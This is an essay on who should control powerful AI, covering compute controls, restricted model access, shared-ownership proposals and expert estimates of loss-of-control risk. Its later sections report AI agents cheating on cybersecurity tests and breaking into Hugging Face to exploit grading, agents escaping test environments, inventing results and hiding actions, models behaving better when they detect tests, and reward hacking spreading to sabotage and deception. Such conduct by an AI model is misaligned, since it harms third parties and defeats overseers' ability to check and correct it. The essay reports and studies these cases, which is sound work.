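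Buterin's own proposal is defensive acceleration (d/acc), in which developers would concentrate on technologies that help people protect themselves, preferably without relying on a central authority. His examples include secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease and tools for checking whether information is true. Hotz wants to make computing cheaper for every purpose, including attacks, whereas Buterin wants to choose which technologies come first. Buterin also doubted that a world of many competing AIs would stay balanced. He had struggled constantly for years to stop a few participants from dominating Ethereum.

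In January 2025, he described an emergency measure for use if legal liability for AI companies proved too weak. Industrial-scale AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Each approval would cover all the chips at once, so the three bodies could not favour one owner over another. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Small machines at home could keep running, but the owner of a large cluster would need other people's permission to use it, which Hotz would be unlikely to call ownership.

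Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, wants AI to follow the spirit of the hobbyists who helped start the personal computer revolution. In the 1960s, computers were huge machines that many on the left associated with the military. A group of "hardware hackers" in California thought that small, cheap ones could set people free, and their movement led to the Apple II. Barak (2026) writes in *All Watched Over* that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", and he includes the AI itself. Amodei has suggested that well-aligned AIs might one day decide how to distribute resources among people, which to Barak looks rather like a benevolent dictatorship.

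Barak acknowledges that the comparison with personal computers is imperfect. Computers became useful to ordinary people as they shrank, while AI has become more capable by using ever larger data centres. Cheap hardware alone may not spread power this time, so he relies more than Hotz does on political choices. Legislators and institutions would have to decide how to weigh safety and efficiency against personal freedom. He also favours safeguards, including those that developers train into their models, as long as people keep checking whether the risks are real and the safeguards work.

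Barak does not want fear to settle the matter, however. He thinks Americans gave up too much freedom for the protection they got, both in the McCarthy era and under the National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed, even though the Soviet spies and the terrorists were real. He also warns that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, just as violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. If he is right, a government that took control of advanced AI during an emergency might not give it up afterwards.

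## The case for few, supervised holders, and proposals for shared ownership

If everyone has a powerful AI system, so do the few people who would use one to kill as many others as they could. A balance of power can deter only people who care what happens afterwards. People who want only a few, closely supervised holders start from this problem. Many of them also worry about who those few would be, and some propose giving the public a share of the control or the profits without giving everyone a system.

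### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, and argues that a technology cannot be un-invented.

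Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a bomb had instead needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and warning them would have revealed it. Governments could not have collected all the glass and metal in the world. Even in the optimistic version of the story, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under constant surveillance.

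Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

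Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction by any punishment. If the figure is exactly one in a million, a technology with 1,000 randomly chosen holders would have a 0.1% chance of reaching such a person. With ten million holders, about ten would be dangerous, and the chance that none are would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Screening can help while there are few holders. Bostrom estimates that once everyone has the technology, even halving the number of dangerous people would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands.

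A general defence would require policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global institutions strong enough to restrain states. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow another. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the danger. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

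For AI, the argument favours controlling the hardware, since inspectors can watch a limited number of data centres more easily than eight billion people. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology: governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Renting AI from a supervised company works similarly. But controlling hardware protects people only if the dangerous step needs a large data centre.

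### Obedient AIs and the first attack

Seth Herd, who researches AI alignment, thinks ordinary rivalry could cause a catastrophe even if alignment works. He expects developers to make the first AGIs follow orders, because that is easier than giving an AI good values of its own and because the people in charge like power. The first owner could try to stop everyone else from building one, but Herd doubts this would happen, because an early AGI would have to rely on sabotage, which might lead to nuclear war, and because few people have the nerve to take over the world.

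AGIs would then spread, each able to improve itself. Sooner or later an owner might order one to hide, build factories, design new weapons and attack before anyone else did. Other owners would know this and so have a reason to attack first. They would all face the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that Hotz and Yudkowsky argued about, with more players joining all the time.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner has a 0.1% chance of attacking in any year, independently of the others, nine owners have a 64% chance of going 50 years without an attack, while a thousand owners have a 37% chance of going one year without one.

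One reader thought Herd's argument contradicted itself. If whoever attacks first wins, the first AGI owner can easily stop everyone else from getting one, so AGIs won't spread. If the first owner can't do that, a later attacker shouldn't be able to win either. A reply in the same discussion was that an attack could succeed but be so bloody that owners put it off while their weapons become more destructive. Herd's argument then holds if a later owner is more ruthless than the first, which becomes more likely as the number of owners grows.

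Other readers doubted that attackers would have such an advantage outside biotechnology. One pointed out that nuclear deterrence has held among nine states and argued that more participants would strengthen it, because everyone else could unite against an aggressor. If so, the owners' decisions are not independent, and the figures above are too pessimistic. Another expected every owner's AI to warn that a fight would be disastrous and to propose ways of cooperating. That advice would be more useful to owners who want to avoid a war but don't know how than to owners who can't trust one another.

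Herd found none of the suggested solutions workable. He concluded that people might survive with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hopes the first people to have an AGI will be frightened enough to share its benefits widely and use it to enforce a halt on further development.

### Keeping dangerous AI scarce

Some people would accept several powerful holders but keep AI away from terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also calculate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if smuggled abroad. Manufacturers could limit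 which other chips each chip can connect to. If that limit applied to the cards in a tinybox, a household could keep its machine but not join it to thousands of others to train a model.

The second part of the plan protects the weights. Companies would guard them against terrorists and disloyal staff, but not against a superpower's spies, because the stronger security needed could take years and drive away many foreign researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, since nobody can recall published weights and terrorists are much more likely to use them. They want governments to agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies would also check who their customers are, so that virologists could use abilities that the public could not.

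The ban on publishing may come too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* reported in early 2025 that some leading models without safeguards already beat experts on numerous virology tests, though doing well on a test is far from making a weapon. Open-weight models have improved since. Chip controls help only while dangerous models need many chips, and two green tinyboxes can already hold a compressed model with a trillion weights. The plan's three backers accept that it is temporary. They want to use the time to stockpile protective equipment and make power and water systems harder to attack.

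Others would go further and have a single project build AGI. In 2024, an advisory commission to the US Congress proposed an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that a developer without close rivals could stop for months if tests went badly, forbid the most dangerous uses and guard its model weights more easily. The paper favours a coalition of countries over the United States alone, mainly to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. But a national project would have fewer governments to consult and probably fewer leaks.

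Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think an American project would provoke China into sabotaging it, since satellites could easily spot the site and no state would passively let a rival dominate it. Secrecy would also weaken control at home. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project until President Roosevelt died. He adds that AGI could make a coup easier by automating the police and the armed forces.

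### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried selective access in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers got similar models. According to Anthropic, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software got access.

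Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools, so a few hundred partners could only be a start.

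Outside reviewers agreed that Claude Mythos Preview was a real advance but disagreed with some of the alarm. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. The institute could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

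Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mostly in exploiting flaws. Its advantage in finding them was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use, so they were also searching harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If older models could have found many of the same flaws, the restriction hurt defenders outside the partner group less than they might have feared, and mainly withheld a tool for writing attacks.

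Selective access gave partners a few months to repair their software, but it could not keep the ability scarce for long. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within six to 12 months. In September, five months after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI released Astra, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity.

Anthropic chose the partners, but the US government could override its choices. When the government ordered the company in June to cut off foreigners from its newer models, some partners kept Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join and then learned that it could not have access. The agency, which helps protect 27 countries, therefore had no say in whether it could use the model.

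Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, objects that the government sent its order in an unpublished letter without public consultation, and warns that a series of such orders can become a set of rules that nobody has openly debated. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares such rules with US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once free encryption software had spread worldwide. Good open-weight models could defeat AI controls in the same way.

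### Sharing control without handing out machines

Several proposals try to keep AI under supervision while giving more people a say in it or a share of what it produces.

| Proposal | Who owns the hardware | Who decides what runs | Who gets the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research commons | Unspecified, with public and charitable money helping to pay | Unspecified, probably a body that allocates time to researchers | Researchers, and everyone else if they publish |
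| Compute shares | Data-centre companies | Each person, within the provider's rules | Each person, or whoever buys the share |
| International consortium | The consortium, in several countries | Member governments, voting largely by investment | Members, with some benefits for countries that follow its rules |
| Open global investment | Companies with shareholders worldwide | Company directors, within government rules | Customers get the AI, and shareholders and tax authorities share the profits |

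In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes that governments, donors, universities and companies pay for a research commons, a shared centre with powerful computers and access to the best models. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons but objects to a few companies deciding who may work on the leading models. His example is an Anthropic policy that could worsen a model's answers, without notice, for people who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but he thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

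Konwinski admits that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. Existing public computers are much smaller than the companies' own. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000. The main funders could capture the commons by choosing which projects get computing time, and companies that lent it models could withdraw them. The commons' managers would also have to decide whether to publish a dangerous model, so they would need some of the power that Konwinski objects to companies having.

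On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether the future might instead need a "universal basic compute", with each person getting a slice of a future model's capacity that they could use, sell or donate to something like cancer research. Divided among eight billion people, 100,000 H100s would give each person about one second of one chip's time a day, enough for some 200 tokens from the trillion-weight model described earlier. A hundred times as many chips would give each person about 20,000 tokens a day, worth less than a dollar at Fable 5.2's price.

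The shares would become more valuable if AI did more of the world's work, but they would give people income more than power. The companies would still own the chips, choose the model and decide which requests to refuse. People who needed money would sell their shares, and rich buyers could accumulate them. A ban on selling would prevent that, but it would also make the shares nearly worthless to anyone with no use for computing.

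Forethought's consortium would share power among governments. It is modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly built a satellite network, with votes that depended largely on investment. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to do the work and forbid the training of advanced AI models outside the project. Other countries that stopped training such models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and a share of the equity, while those that refused would be shut out of trade in AI.

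The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or choosing its aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders (two-thirds), so any four founders could block such a decision. Companies and private investors could buy up to 23% of the equity but would get no votes. If they bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so the founders' consent could be the only real check on these decisions.

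Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so Forethought would give every founder a switch that could turn the computers off. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and at least six founders would have to agree before the weights could be put together. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and an American government determined to seize it could try then. The other founders would also have to be willing to defy a country that most of them rely on for defence.

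Bostrom's "open global investment" proposal would leave AI to one or more companies but encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to nationalise the companies. This is close to what already exists, and became closer when Anthropic went public in November. He argues that the plan is more realistic than creating a new world body, and that rival countries would have less reason to race against or sabotage a project they partly owned.

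Bostrom also thinks it would be fairer than an American state project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. An American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if all Americans shared it equally, while the figure for world share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal by this measure. Bostrom replies that governments would tax some of the profits, and that charities and pension funds could invest for people who can't afford shares.

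Owning shares doesn't guarantee much say in a company. In Bostrom's illustration, the three classes of share carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each, and founders could get the most powerful class. If 1% of all shares were in the top class, 9% in the middle and 90% in the lowest, the top class would carry 85% of the votes. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders have a reason to resist. He also hopes that politicians and wealthy people who own shares will protect the companies from seizure, but the same people might oppose safety rules that cut into profits.

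One critic objected that the plan would reward company leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that tax systems don't generally punish people for that now, and that his model allows for higher taxes. A harder problem is whether investors could rely on the host government's promises. He suggests putting data centres in several countries and letting a group of foreign governments switch off those in the United States if the US government broke its promises. Without a protection like this, an order like the one in June could leave foreign shareholders with their dividends but no access to the AI they partly owned.

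## How likely loss of control is, and whether waiting lowers the risk

Whether to wait depends on how likely people would be to lose control if someone launched a superintelligence today, and on how fast that likelihood falls as researchers do more safety work. Most arguments about AI concern only the size of the danger, but people who agree on its size can still disagree about waiting.

Suppose Ann and Ben both put today's risk at 20%. Ann expects safety research to lower it by a tenth each year, and Ben by a hundredth. After a year, Ann would put the risk at 18% and Ben at 19.8%. If only people now alive count, waiting a year has to raise the chance of success by roughly 0.8% to make up for the people who die in that time, so Ann should wait and Ben should launch. Carla thinks today's risk is only 2% but that a year's work would halve it, so she should also wait, even though she is much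 less worried than Ben.

Surveys of experts don't measure either number directly. Respondents usually estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, given whatever precautions people end up taking. An expert who trusts developers to solve the problem in time will give a low estimate, even if they think launching today would very likely be catastrophic.

### What experts estimate

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the best-known survey, which they describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. They asked 1,321 of these how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential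 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Which average one uses matters a lot because, in Bostrom's basic timing model, a starting risk of 5% never justifies waiting more than a few months, while one of 20% can justify waiting years.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply to the survey. AI Impacts, which ran it, answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Worried researchers therefore didn't produce the result, but many answers were guesses about something the respondent had rarely considered.

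Researchers at University College London asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and got 3,718 usable answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment or control, and 11% malicious use. Karanam thinks these results should temper talk of extinction. But a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The response rate was also only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

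Technical researchers may have become more worried over the past decade. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. When asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do most human jobs, respondents gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%. The average was 24% among people who had attended AGI conferences and 8% among the most cited AI researchers. The 2023 mean of 16.2% is about twice that 8%, though the questions differed.

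The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has newer estimates from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall figures and the forecasts of four leading AI models, which answered a similar question in September.

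| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures concern deaths from any use of AI. They could include a plague that terrorists made with AI's help, but would exclude a takeover that left most people alive. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and they may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, a year after the forecast. One early result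 is weak evidence, but if progress is generally faster than the panel expected, its figures for rapid progress are more relevant.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the 2023 survey's question. Their overall estimate was 10%, and almost all gave loss of control as the most likely cause. These forecasts add less evidence than they seem to, because the models learned from what people have written about the subject.

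A panel of 272 experts gave much more alarming figures, but for a much milder kind of catastrophe. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the panel saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 categories of risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a single cyberattack would count if it were expensive enough.

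### The warning from Christiano, and the sceptics

In November 2026, Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto and began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, while people are as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the American military. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real risk is much lower because developers will take more care, but he still considers it exceptionally high.

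Christiano has no mathematical model for these figures and calls any number a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). His lectures better explain why the risk depends on what people do. His coin-flip estimate assumes development with few precautions, so it is closer than the surveys to the risk of launching before anyone does more safety work. His lower estimate for the real world accounts for the safety work he expects.

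Individual estimates of the chance of AI "doom" range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Hinton at 10–20% and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, at less than 0.01%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future soon after building powerful AI. At the time, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

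LeCun has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not have it. He expects engineers to build limits into AI and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines. If he is right, the risk is low and ordinary engineering will lower it further. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did a lot of damage without any urge to dominate, while trying only to do well on a test.

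Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, questions whether general intelligence will keep speeding up its own growth. Some programs can already propose and test changes to their own code, but that doesn't show that the speed-up will continue. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled is evidence of a speed-up, although one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. A slower process would give people more chances to correct mistakes, but they still might not be able to control the result.

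Discussion alone does little to bring the two sides together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting events, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of nearly 20 percentage points by only about one. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group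 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm of some kind. Part of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage.

### What current models do

In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited broad agreement that AI at the time was not capable enough to escape human control, but found no agreement on how likely future systems were to do so. Developers have since gained more direct evidence of how their systems can go wrong.

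In July 2026, around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about exploiting the grading system, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

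Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Christiano also thinks it unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. That is a large exception, since a system without that ambition might stop once it had its grade. But it is less reassuring if keeping a high grade ever requires the system to stop people from correcting it.

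There had been other cases before the attack. In May, METR had listed 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

Agents can also influence one another. Mother Jones reported that during the Hugging Face attack, one agent tried to delay an experiment that would make it fail individually, but it had written that it should obey the collective and apparently changed its mind. David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, called the agents a "complex mini-society" and said they had developed their own dialect and hierarchy. A developer who tests a model only on its own could miss how it behaves in a group.

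Alignment methods have had successes too. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, trained models to consider rules against secretive behaviour before acting. The training cut the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules or withheld information from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did, so some of the improvement may vanish outside the laboratory. Even if the 0.4% rate held, a system that did a million similar tasks a day would act secretively 4,000 times a day.

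In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage their work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This was apparently because it no longer associated cheating with being untrustworthy in general. The result is encouraging because a small change in the instructions had a large effect, but it also shows that the effects of the original training were hard to predict.

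Christiano calls the existing fixes promising but partial. When developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. So a fall in detected cheating is good news only if developers haven't become worse at detecting it.

### Why a superintelligence might behave differently

All this evidence comes from systems that people can still overpower. A model that could not win a conflict has little to gain by starting one, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence about those goals than the same behaviour would be in a stronger system. Astra could often recognise a test. A superintelligence would probably do better, and it might also produce work that no person could check.

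Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* gives another reason why good behaviour might not last. Developers give an AI a goal and a description of what it must not do, but they can't list every unacceptable act. If the AI can't easily reach its goal within the rules, it has a reason to look for actions that obey their wording but not their purpose, much as a company's lawyers look for gaps in a tax law. A more capable AI would find more of these gaps, so rules that once worked well could fail.

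Bad behaviour may not carry over to future models either. Today's models learn to cheat partly because their training rewards them for passing tests, and developers could change the training. People who would build soon can therefore dismiss some incidents as faults in early products. People who would wait often treat misbehaviour as a serious warning but good behaviour as weak reassurance. This may be reasonable, though it can look like a refusal to accept good news.

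Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that present methods are unsound, meaning they would produce a dangerous superintelligence. If the methods are sound, 95% of systems like today's would pass a certain test. If they are unsound, 80% would still pass, because weak systems mostly behave well. A pass then lowers the estimate from 20% to about 17%, while a failure raises it to 50%. But if 15% of systems built with sound methods would fail, rather than 5%, because early products often have harmless faults, a failure raises the estimate to only 25%. The two sides can therefore see the same agents break the same rules and draw very different conclusions if they disagree about how often such faults occur in technology that later turns out well.

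### What a delay could achieve

Waiting lowers the risk only if researchers learn something or improve their methods in that time, and the AI they are trying to control doesn't improve even faster. If developers stop making models more capable, each improvement in alignment makes those models safer, but if they carry on, the newest models can become harder to control even as methods improve every year. Christiano estimated a three-year risk at 15% in September and as "high" in November. These estimates aren't precise enough to show a trend, but he said the last three to six months had been extremely alarming.

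LEAP provides some indirect evidence that more time lowers the risk. Its experts thought the risk by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. But the slow scenario also has weaker AI in 2030 and perhaps for decades afterwards, so the comparison mixes the benefit of more time with that of not having dangerous systems.

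In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the past century's technological changes arriving ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. AI could speed up research much more than it speeds up parliaments or negotiations. Going more slowly could then reduce the danger even if it did nothing for alignment research, because people would have time to notice a failure and agree on what to do about it.

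The MIT panel also estimated that cost-effective precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe in all 24 categories. The chance stayed above 5% in every category, but above 10% in only five, which did not include AI pursuing unintended goals. This suggests the experts thought safety work would reduce the danger but not remove it. However, the panel was considering the next five years, and its definition of catastrophe was much broader than loss of control.

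Some arguments for a halt assume that waiting lowers the risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can either race to superintelligence or pause. They assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe and assign pausing the maximum level of safety. They base the 15% partly on the 2023 survey, in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That makes 15% a defensible guess, but the survey doesn't measure how much of the risk a pause would remove. If a pause removed only a tenth of it, the risk would be 13.5% when the race resumed.

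Nobody has good measurements of how fast the risk falls. The test in which secretive behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% covered only a few kinds of behaviour, in models far weaker than superintelligence. A similar fall in the risk from superintelligence would be extraordinary progress, and people who think such results carry over can expect a short delay to be very valuable. Some who doubt that they carry over may expect to need decades of work, or a new kind of AI, before launching. Others conclude that researchers can learn little until they have a stronger system to study, and would keep building until they do.

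### More owners, more tests and more untested systems

If many people owned suitable hardware, more people could look for faults in AI models. A company that keeps its weights secret decides who may test its models and what they may publish. Anyone with an open-weight model and a machine to run it can study its inner workings and repeat other people's experiments. If each independent team has a 5% chance of finding a certain dangerous fault, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 teams will find it. The figure would be lower if the teams all used the same tests. Even after the fault was found, some owners would keep using the faulty weights, because nobody could force them to switch.

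Owners can train their models further as well as study them, but each new version is a new system, and few owners would pay for thorough tests. If 1,000 owners each made a version with a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 10%. An escaped system based on present open-weight models might commit fraud or break into computers, but it would be unlikely to overpower a country. The danger would be much greater if those owners had enough hardware to train models stronger than any that outsiders had tested. Household machines that only run existing models therefore add less to this risk than independent training clusters do.

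Private ownership also makes a faulty system harder to stop, because no company can shut down the copies on a million machines in people's homes. One member of the MIT panel, quoted by IDM, asked who could audit agents linked across the United States, Europe and Asia, and thought no one would know what was going on if 100 or 200 of them worked together. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have influenced one another, which gives that worry some support. Agents on different owners' machines might do the same, even if each had behaved well when its owner tested it.

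## Who owns the hardware, and whether a machine for everyone would even out power

Very few people own a machine that can run a leading AI model. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Hotz and others who want many people to own hardware would have to reverse that trend. Whether this would even out power depends on what households and the largest owners could each do with their machines.

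### Owners and users

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need time to install them, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that some 60 very large sites accounted for 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or about 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a total of 44 million, but the count includes unfinished sites. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that raw compute grows 2.6 times a year, which would give about 32 million by mid-2026 and some 50 million by now.

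Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google, meanwhile, rents out much of what it owns, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI gives these rough estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

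| Company | Owned | Used for its leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | Probably under half of what it owned |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Roughly half of what it owned |
| OpenAI | Very few | 1.7 million |
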